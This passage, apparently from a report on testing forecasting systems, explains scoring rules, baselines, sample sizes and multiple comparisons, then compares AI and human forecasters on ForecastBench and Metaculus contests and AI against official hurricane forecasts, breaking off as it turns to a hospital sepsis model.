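The logarithmic score suits uses in which a confident mistake would be disastrous, but it is sensitive to errors in the recorded outcomes. Paleka and colleagues analyse a simple case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who knows every true probability gets a better logarithmic score by never forecasting below 9% or above 91%.

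Evaluators often cap the penalty at about 6.9 by treating probabilities below 0.1% as 0.1%. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that the capped rule is no longer proper. If an event's true probability is 0.01%, a forecaster who says 0% instead gets the same penalty when the event happens and a slightly better score when it does not. This matters little unless the test contains many extreme probabilities.

The choice of scoring rule can affect which system scores best. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to forecast, rewarding each copy with a different proper scoring rule. On 965 new questions, the copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1653 for the copy trained on the logarithmic score), and that second copy had the best logarithmic score. Gaps this small could easily be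 due to chance, but a ranking that changes with the rule is a good reason to name the main rule before the test.

### Skill scores and baselines

A skill score allows for how predictable the questions were by comparing the system's score with a baseline's on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (system's score / baseline's score).

A perfect system has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative skill.

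The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to have skill. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, a small Qwen model scored 0.234 on the later questions. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so the model's skill against that baseline is 0.06. But the answers were unevenly split between "yes" and "no", and a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" answers scored 0.216. Against this second baseline, the Qwen model's skill is −0.08. The best model in the test, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 0.183, which is a skill of 0.15 against the same baseline.

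The minimum baseline is a past average, such as how often similar events happened before. Li and colleagues calculated their average from the test outcomes, which makes it slightly harder to beat than any average available beforehand. If 37% of past events happened and 32% of the test events do, the past average scores worse by only (0.37 − 0.32)², or 0.0025.

For someone deciding whether to replace an existing model, the baseline should be that model. If the system received a prediction as part of its input, the baseline should be that prediction, since the system could have copied it. Suppose a market price scores 0.200, the past average scores 0.216, and a system given the price scores 0.199. Its skill is 0.08 against the average but only 0.005 against the price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov record the price at the deadline for submitting forecasts, so that neither the price nor the system's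 forecast reflects later news.

Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score the gain from dishonest forecasts becomes negligible over many questions. The difference between the forecaster's score and the baseline's score avoids this problem, because the forecaster cannot influence the baseline's score. It is also easier to test statistically.

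An average score may not show which kinds of questions a system predicts well. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about rare events with a 5% chance and 50 about events with a 50% chance. A system that predicts the rare events perfectly but gives a 50% forecast for each of the others scores 0.125. A system that gives a 5% forecast for every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others gets a better score, 0.099. If the rare events are the ones users care about, the evaluator should score them separately.

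### Good calibration without skill

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate calibration from the ability to tell cases apart. Group the forecasts by their stated probability, and the Brier score becomes (exactly, if the forecasts within each group are equal)

uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened. It is the same for every forecaster. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and b. A forecaster who always predicts b scores zero on both reliability and resolution, and so is perfectly calibrated but shows no skill.

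For one of the Claude Opus models, Li and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.215, a reliability of 0.012 and a resolution of 0.034, which give a score of 0.193. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.181. The model's main weakness was in distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones.

Calibration alone can rank a less useful forecaster above a more useful one. Paleka and colleagues describe 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1% and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to the rest. The second forecaster looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the favourites won instead of 10%, but has a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

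### How many questions a test needs

To compare a system with a baseline, the evaluator subtracts the system's score from the baseline's on each question and averages the differences. Some questions are hard for both, and subtracting removes much of this shared variation. In the test by Li and colleagues, judging by the published intervals for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, pairing the scores this way nearly halved the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average. Without pairing, the researchers would have needed three to four times as many questions for the same precision.

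If the differences have standard deviation s, the average of n independent differences has a standard error of s/√n. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level declares a difference real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, δ must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. So δ = 2.80 × s/√n, which gives

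n = (2.80 × s/δ)².

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general version that allows for randomness in the models' answers.

For a true difference of 0.01 in Brier score and a standard deviation of 0.15, n is (2.80 × 15)², or about 1,764 questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov get 1,392 for the same values because they test only whether the system is better, not whether it is worse.

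A standard deviation of 0.15 is realistic for the difference in squared error between two forecasters. If their forecasts for an event differ by g and the event's true probability is q, this standard deviation is 2g√(q(1 − q)), which is at most g. Forecasters who typically differ by 15 percentage points therefore produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. The comparisons by Li and colleagues imply values from about 0.13 to 0.21.

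Small tests are unreliable even when they find a significant difference. With 200 questions and the same standard deviation, the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 is only about 16%. A measured difference would have to exceed 0.021 to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would be at least twice the true difference.

### Why related questions count for less

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose a test includes five questions about each central bank meeting, on topics such as the interest rate, the exchange rate and bond prices. A surprise at the meeting can raise or lower the system's score on all five at once, so the fifth question adds less information than the first.

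If questions come in groups of m and the differences within a group have correlation ρ, the evaluator must multiply the required number of questions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For groups of five questions with a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the test needs about 3,900 questions instead of 1,760. The multiplier is also the denominator in the formula for the effective number of votes. Five such questions are therefore worth about 2.3 independent ones, and questions about one meeting are never worth more than about 3.3, however many there are.

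| True difference in Brier score | Independent questions | Groups of five, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7,060 | 15,500 |
| 0.01 | 1,760 | 3,900 |
| 0.02 | 440 | 970 |
| 0.05 | 70 | 155 |

The effect can be much larger. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's score, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of models ranked next to each other on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The test was too small to separate four of the pairs when the analysis treated questions as independent, and six when it grouped them by subject.

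Repeated runs of the same question are also related. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each of its programming tasks 13 times, and the multiplier ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the measure. At 12.4, the 13 runs provide only slightly more information than a single run.

When the groups are the same size, the simplest correction is to average the differences within each group and calculate the standard error from those averages. Outcomes that have something in common, such as a meeting, an election or a storm, belong in the same group.

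### Winning a leaderboard by gambling

In the extreme case, one event decides every answer, as when ten questions about next year's policies all depend on which of two candidates wins an election. If each candidate has a 50% chance, a calibrated forecaster says 50% on all ten questions and always gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who commits to one candidate scores 0 if that candidate wins and 1 if not. That forecaster's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but they still beat the calibrated forecaster half the time. If two forecasters commit to different candidates, one of them is certain to score 0 and finish first.

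A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score, rather than to come first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes how contests that reward only the top ranks encourage forecasters to state more extreme probabilities than they believe. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said they designed their answers to maximise the chance of winning.

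This can happen even if AI developers don't intend to gamble. If many systems enter and some favour one candidate in an election, those that happen to favour the winner will rank highest, and users will pick them. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models make such consistent bets. They recommend testing over several separate periods with different forecast dates, so that any one election affects only one period.

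Forecasters can also improve an average score by skipping difficult questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster who wants to protect an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. Every system should therefore answer the same questions. If some answers are missing, the evaluator can limit the comparison of two systems to the questions both answered, as Li and colleagues did after Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to 1,152 of about 1,500 questions. The evaluator should also report how many answers are missing, because a system may fail more often on hard questions.

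### Testing many systems at once

Testing many systems produces false findings by chance. If 20 systems are no better or worse than the baseline and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ significantly from the baseline at the 5% level. With 1,760 questions and a standard deviation of 0.15 in the per-question score difference, the best of the 20 will appear to beat the baseline by about 0.007 on average.

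The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 20 systems the level becomes 0.25%, and the number of independent questions needed to detect a difference of 0.01 rises from 1,760 to about 3,360. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences:

1. Calculate each comparison's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one.
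2. Compare the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is above its limit. Only the comparisons before it count as findings.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, which suits an early search for promising systems. Whichever method the evaluator uses, they have to apply it to every comparison they made. For this reason, the software library *evalci* (2026) corrects across all pairs of models, of which there are 190 when 20 models are compared.

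Li and colleagues made five comparisons between models and found two significant differences. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 0.024, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.1 by 0.009. The published interval for the Opus comparison implies a p-value of about 0.03. This is above Holm's limit of 0.0125 for the second-smallest of five p-values, so only the Qwen difference remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

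Luck can also decide the winner of a large contest. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors in their probabilities ranging from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. Their forecasts and scores were nearly the same, while a few of the many less accurate contestants got lucky. The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. Aldous assumed that contestants err independently, which is doubtful for people and more so for AI systems. Still, the evaluator should retest a contest's winner on new questions before relying on its score.

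### A plan to register before the test

The evaluator can prevent many of these problems by publishing a dated plan before the first outcome. The example below is for a system that receives a market price and is designed to improve on it.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system forecasts economic events better than the market price it receives |
| System | Model version, prompt, search tools and other software; one forecast per question |
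| Questions | All yes-or-no economic questions that open on a named market from a fixed date, up to 3,900; about five per announcement |
| Deadline | Forecasts sealed 24 hours after each question opens |
| Outcome | The market's published result; a person who has not seen the forecasts settles disputes |
| Exclusions | Only questions that the market cancels |
| Missing forecasts | Replaced by the market price, and counted in the report |
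| Main score | Brier score; logarithmic score reported as well |
| Baseline | Market price at the deadline |
| Analysis | Average difference with a 95% interval, calculated from the averages for each announcement; Holm's method if there are several systems |
| Success | The whole interval is above 0 |
| Failure | The whole interval is below 0.01, the smallest improvement worth paying for |
| Inconclusive | Any other result; more questions require a new plan |

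The entry for the system needs the most detail. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers. Some of the papers left out the software around the model, and none of the eight on agents reported what the agents cost to run.

The plan also fixes the number of questions, because an evaluator who keeps adding questions until the result is significant will find false differences far more than 5% of the time.

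The failure entry works only if the test is large enough. With 3,900 questions in groups of five and a within-group correlation of 0.3, the interval extends about 0.007 on either side of the average. A system with no advantage then has about an 80% chance of meeting the definition of failure. With 200 independent questions, the interval extends 0.021 on either side, so a system would meet that definition only if it did worse than the market by more than 0.011.

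## AI forecasters against human forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become about as accurate as superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually good predictions. The evidence came from ForecastBench, a live test the institute has run since 2024. Metaculus runs a separate series of live contests, now called FutureEval, between AI forecasting systems ("bots") and professional human forecasters.

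The dispute over both contests is whether the comparison with humans is fair and how much of the AI systems' accuracy comes from market prices they were shown. Leaked outcomes, which can invalidate backtests, are less of a concern because forecasters in both contests answer before the events happen.

### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. The institute has since changed some details, including the size of the question sets and the scoring.

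1. Draw the questions. Every night, a program collects questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting sites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other five are public datasets, from which the program fills in templates, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date.
2. Fix the set. Every two weeks, the program samples a set of questions, which it fixes ten days before the deadline. It attaches a current value to each question. For a market question, this is the market price or the site's crowd forecast, and forecasters can see it.
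3. Collect the forecasts. Developers get the questions 24 hours before the deadline. The sets originally had 1,000 questions, too many for a person to answer in a day, and now have 500, half of them from markets. Each market question needs one probability. Each dataset question needs up to eight, for dates from one week to ten years ahead.
4. Wait. The program looks up new results every night. A system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits.
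5. Score the forecasts. The program calculates Brier scores, adjusts them for the difficulty of the questions, and gives market and dataset questions equal weight.

In the original design, the institute scored forecasts on open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. This gives results before the questions resolve, but it rewards agreement with the crowd even when the crowd is wrong.

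In July 2024, the institute gave 39 superforecasters nine days to work on a set of 200 questions. Each person first answered 20 of them alone. About halfway through the nine days, they became able to see and discuss each other's forecasts. Each question received forecasts from about eight people on average, and the human benchmark is the median of those forecasts.

In the first results, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and a sample of the general public scored 0.121. The best AI system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with market prices provided and 0.136 without them. The prices improved its score on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107 but left its score on dataset questions at 0.138.

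### The parity finding

Two weeks before the institute's announcement, Alexander (2026) argued in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI was overtaking the best human forecasters. Some of the evidence came from founders of forecasting companies, one of whom said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Trading profits depend on real outcomes, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to publicize their results.

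The institute's comparison covers every system that entered. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning and produce a final probability.

The institute tested the hypothesis that each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the tests found no significant difference. This doesn't establish equal accuracy, because a test with too few questions can also give large p-values even when accuracy differs. To establish parity, the institute would have to decide in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence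 interval for the gap is within that limit.

The institute also reported that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute considers the market result more significant because language models may be better than people at looking up data series and past averages, while market questions often require judgement about one-off events.

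The announcement lists several caveats:

- The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical method that links them to today's systems becomes less reliable over time.
- The rankings may change as more questions resolve.
- Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

The institute promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

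### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* about a week later. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in human forecasters staying ahead of AI. But anyone can check most of its objections against ForecastBench's published design and data.

Good Judgment's main objection is that the institute compared improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. The institute had acknowledged this. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The criticism about updating is fair, but the one about working alone is only partly right, because the second half of the 2024 exercise was a group stage.

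Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test judgement. One of the institute's examples asks whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a forecaster can approach with sports statistics. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. It also says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, though it calls the sample small.

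Its last objection is that some systems may simply repeat the market price. The institute had found earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times backtest on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but showed in its written reasoning that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. With only eight scheduled decisions a year, the test covers too few to distinguish a small advantage from luck.

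Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. Alaska's result was not yet known, but superforecasters would be ahead whichever candidate won.

This is weak evidence too. Iowa accounts for about 40% of the gap. Superforecasters gave the Democratic candidate there a 52% chance, Polymarket gave 43%, and the Democrat won. Superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats who won in Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. A single national swing towards the Democrats could have decided all four races.

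### What copying the price would score

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used ForecastBench's public data and code to work out what a forecaster would score by simply repeating the market price. ForecastBench reports results on an index where higher is better. For market questions it is

index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C)),

where A is the forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average Brier score over all market questions. On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769.

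A forecaster who repeated the market price from the day of the deadline would have A = 0 and an index of 72.26. But the price in the question set is ten days older and slightly less accurate. Its Brier score is worse by 0.0076, so a forecaster who copied it would get

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93.

The table compares this result with others on market questions. The baseline models are ordinary language models that the institute runs itself, without the search tools that outside entrants may use.

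| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 50 |
| Baseline models, price not shown | 51.5 |
| Baseline models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.93 |
| Copying the price on deadline day | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without seeing the market price, the baseline models did little better on market questions than answering 50% every time. Seeing the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they would have done better still by submitting it unchanged. Nearly all of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the people who set the price. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than copying the market price would have.

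Dominus also tested each of 527 entries against the market price on deadline day. After correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came close. With 527 tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.0001 to be significant on its own. The deadline-day price is harder to beat than the price in the question set, though a system with web access could have looked it up.

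Dominus argues that the two p-values need no correction, because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark in 2024, before any of the outcomes. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out in July because it already led the leaderboard, perhaps partly through luck.

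On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003. By the usual formula, their skill against the market is

1 − 0.0830/0.1003 = 0.17.

They removed about a sixth of the market's squared error. This figure is imprecise because there were so few questions. If we treat the market's score as fixed, the published interval corresponds to a skill of about 0.02 to 0.35.

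The superforecasters also had the market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. This partly answers Good Judgment's complaint about copying, since both sides could use the prices and can be compared by how much they improved on them. Cassi beat the market's Brier score by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, but on different questions, asked about two years apart. The comparison underrates Cassi if prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, because a given margin is then harder to achieve, and overrates it if they have become less accurate.

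Even without this problem, the comparison could easily miss a real difference. If Cassi's system were only as good as the market and the superforecasters were better by 0.0173, a standard test on this many market questions would detect the difference only about 30% of the time, judging by the published intervals.

A system can match market prices closely without copying them. In one of the top 30 entries, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. But half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where any well-informed forecaster will be close to the market. A better test is to run the same system with and without the price, as the institute does with its baseline models. No such comparison exists for the outside entrants, including Cassi.

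Index values from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. It fell because C rose by 37% as the questions in the pool became harder for the market. The margin over the market, A, is a better figure to follow over time.

### The FutureEval contests

The Metaculus contests avoid several of these problems because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest, which had 173 bots. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

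The main comparison is between a team of Pros and a team of ten leading bots. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus chooses the ten bots by their scores on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot that was lucky on those questions gets no advantage in the comparison with the Pros.

For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened).

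A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, brings the series up to date:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
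| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The interval for summer 2026 is estimated from the published two-sided p-value of 0.935. The Pros led by 0.26 points per question, which is far too small a lead to distinguish from zero. The bots clearly improved between the middle of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but the further change in the summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise.

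A single season can reliably detect only a large difference. The spring results imply that a contest of 99 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 5 points. Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions to have the same chance of detecting a gap of 1.25 points.

In the spring, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, although the average scores were nearly equal. Winning more questions does not necessarily show greater skill, because counting wins, unlike averaging scores, ignores the size of mistakes and so favours confident forecasters. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 95% while another says 90%. The first will score better nine times out of ten, by about 5 points, and worse the tenth time, by about 69 points, so the first forecaster's average score will be about 2 points lower.

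The best individual forecasters are still mostly people. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. In the summer only four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Luck affects individual rankings more than it affects the team comparison, but both changed in the bots' favour over the past year.

Results from an open tournament are similar. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's Summer Cup in late August, before the contest ended. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

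### Larger teams of bots

Adding more bots to a team can also make it much worse. In the summer results, a team of the ten leading bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as bad as the leading bots' result in 2024.

In the spring, the best bot scored −4.51 on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, which suggests that combining a few good bots can cancel out some of their individual errors. Larger teams did worse, and performance levelled off at around 50 members.

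One reason is that the median reflects the typical member, and the typical bot is a much weaker forecaster than the top ten. Shared errors probably contribute as well. In the spring, Metaculus ran more than a third of the bots, all with the same prompt and many with the same news service. The published results don't separate the two effects, but Metaculus could do so by comparing teams that have equal size and average skill but differ in how correlated their members' errors are.

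The lesson for anyone combining forecasts is to choose members by their record on real outcomes.

### Prompts tuned to the community forecast

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers look for a target that is available sooner. One option is the community forecast, the combined prediction of Metaculus users, which is available while a question is still open. Metaculus used an automated search to find a prompt that brought the forecasts of a GPT-4.1 bot closer to the community's.

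The tuned prompt beat the original when Metaculus compared both with the community forecast. But when Metaculus ran both in a live contest in autumn 2025, the tuned prompt did worse, averaging 2.76 points per question against 4.71 for the original. Each answered just over 350 questions.

One plausible reason is that the community forecast was out of date, because users do not revise their predictions every day. The questions used for tuning may also have differed from those in the contest. More fundamentally, the method penalises a bot for disagreeing with the crowd even when the bot is right. If the crowd says 60% and a bot correctly works out that the chance is 85%, tuning will push the bot back towards 60%. This matters more as bots approach the crowd's accuracy, because more of their disagreements with it will be improvements.

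The result is only suggestive, because the gap is about 2 points and the averages for single bots in these contests typically have a margin of error of 3 or 4 points. A GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt also came seventh among the 65 that Metaculus ran in the spring, so prompt tuning does not always do harm. It is safer to use the community forecast to reject poor prompts early and then choose among the rest by their results on resolved questions.

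### What the two contests support together

Both contests indicate that the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on public questions that resolve within months. FutureEval provides the better evidence because both sides answer the same questions, its human forecasts are current, and its Pros can discuss their answers. The last two features meet Good Judgment's objections about old forecasts and isolated forecasters. Either side could still have a modest advantage. The spring interval, for example, is compatible with the bots giving the actual outcome 5% less probability than the Pros, or 2% more.

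ForecastBench also compares AI systems with the market, which is often the more useful comparison for a buyer. If a market already covers a question, the buyer can see its price for free, and most AI entries were less accurate than the market. The buyer should therefore ask how a system's forecasts compared with the market price at the time each was made. If there is no market, the buyer should ask for results from questions where the system saw no crowd forecast. The baseline models' 51.5 shows how much accuracy a bare language model can lose without one, though a system with good search tools would probably lose less.

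The systems that matched human forecasters were the leaders among hundreds, and they used software for research and for combining forecasts. Neither contest therefore supports trusting an arbitrary language model, or the majority view of many models, as much as a skilled forecaster. The results also do not extend to distant events. ForecastBench collects forecasts for up to ten years ahead, but the three-year forecasts from its first round cannot be scored until 2027, and the ten-year ones not until 2034.

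## Outcome tests in weather, medicine, economics and research

Questions in forecasting contests often take months to resolve, but hurricane forecasters find out within five days how far off they were, and their forecasts can't affect the storm. Outcomes in medicine, economics and research are less convenient for testing, and tests in those fields have taken longer to lead to corrections in the systems tested.

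### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical storm in its area. It predicts the storm's position and maximum wind at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, the NHC compares the forecasts with the "best track", its reconstruction of each storm's position and strength. The track error is the distance between the predicted and reconstructed positions.

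In 2025 the NHC began using AI models in its daily work, including one from Google DeepMind. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe how they trained the DeepMind model on decades of global weather data and best tracks of past storms. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the NHC's official results for the model's first season. The table shows average track errors in nautical miles, with both forecasters scored on the same cases.

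| Hours ahead | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: DeepMind | Cases | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

The report says that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the NHC in the Atlantic up to 72 hours ahead, although the model's error at 72 hours was 18% lower than the NHC's. The NHC's baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but no information about the atmosphere. The baseline's Atlantic error at 72 hours was 293.5 nautical miles, so the NHC's skill was 0.72 and DeepMind's was 0.77.

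The National Weather Service, the NHC's parent agency, has told the public that the official forecast is better than any individual model. The 2025 track results contradict this for 13 of the 16 combinations of ocean and lead time. The claim is better supported for wind speed, where the NHC and the model were about equally accurate in the Atlantic and the NHC was more accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

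The live results also support an earlier backtest. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as other models' two-day forecasts. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its average error at 72 hours was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the 65.2 of the European weather centre's physics-based model at 48 hours, a gain of almost exactly a day. The gain over the NHC's forecasters, who combine many models, was only about nine hours.

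These averages are less certain than the number of cases suggests. Successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors, and the Atlantic comparison covers only about a dozen storms because the model was not yet available for the first two. If ten storms had ten forecasts each, and the differences between the two forecasters correlated at 0.5 within a storm, the 100 forecasts would carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The 0.5 is an assumption, but with so few independent forecasts, the five-day results could favour the NHC in one ocean and DeepMind in the other by chance.

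The 2026 season is therefore a valuable second test. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) combines results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% lower than the NHC's in five-day forecasts, and the two were about level on wind speed. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported in mid-October that DeepMind was still ahead on track. Most of this evidence probably comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) quotes NOAA's figure of 20 named storms for the eastern Pacific.

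Final figures may differ from preliminary ones. In November 2025, Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* reported preliminary data in which DeepMind's model led on both track and wind speed in both oceans. But the NHC's final report ranks at least one specialised hurricane model above DeepMind's on wind speed in the eastern Pacific at every lead time beyond 48 hours.

### Independence in the hurricane test

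The two forecasters are not independent. Google DeepMind says that its model helped the NHC predict how quickly Hurricane Melissa would strengthen before it hit Jamaica in 2025. The official forecast therefore already contains some of the AI model's information, much as forecasts on ForecastBench contain market prices. The comparison shows that the NHC would have had smaller track errors at most lead times if it had copied the model, but it cannot show how well the NHC would have done without AI.

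Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) had a reason not to copy the computer model, because a model's predicted track can shift back and forth every six hours and officials who order evacuations need a stable forecast. The NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts jumped around while the NHC's moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the 2026 figures, thought the NHC had settled on the right track sooner. Average error therefore measures only part of what users care about.

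The best track also has weaknesses as an anchor. The NHC compiles it, and the NHC's own forecasts are scored against it. DeepMind's model trained on earlier best tracks and may have learned the NHC's conventions. The best track also smooths the storm's path and can differ from the true position by five to ten miles. This difference matters little at 72 hours, but at 12 hours, when both sets of forecasts had Atlantic errors of about 20 nautical miles, it could hide a real difference between them.

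Franklin and two of the NHC report's authors also co-wrote the paper by Alet and colleagues. This overlap would be a serious concern if scoring required much judgement, but the NHC applied its standard rules, and comparing a forecast with a storm's actual path gives scorers little opportunity for favouritism.

### A sepsis alert and a screening trial

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when Wong and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

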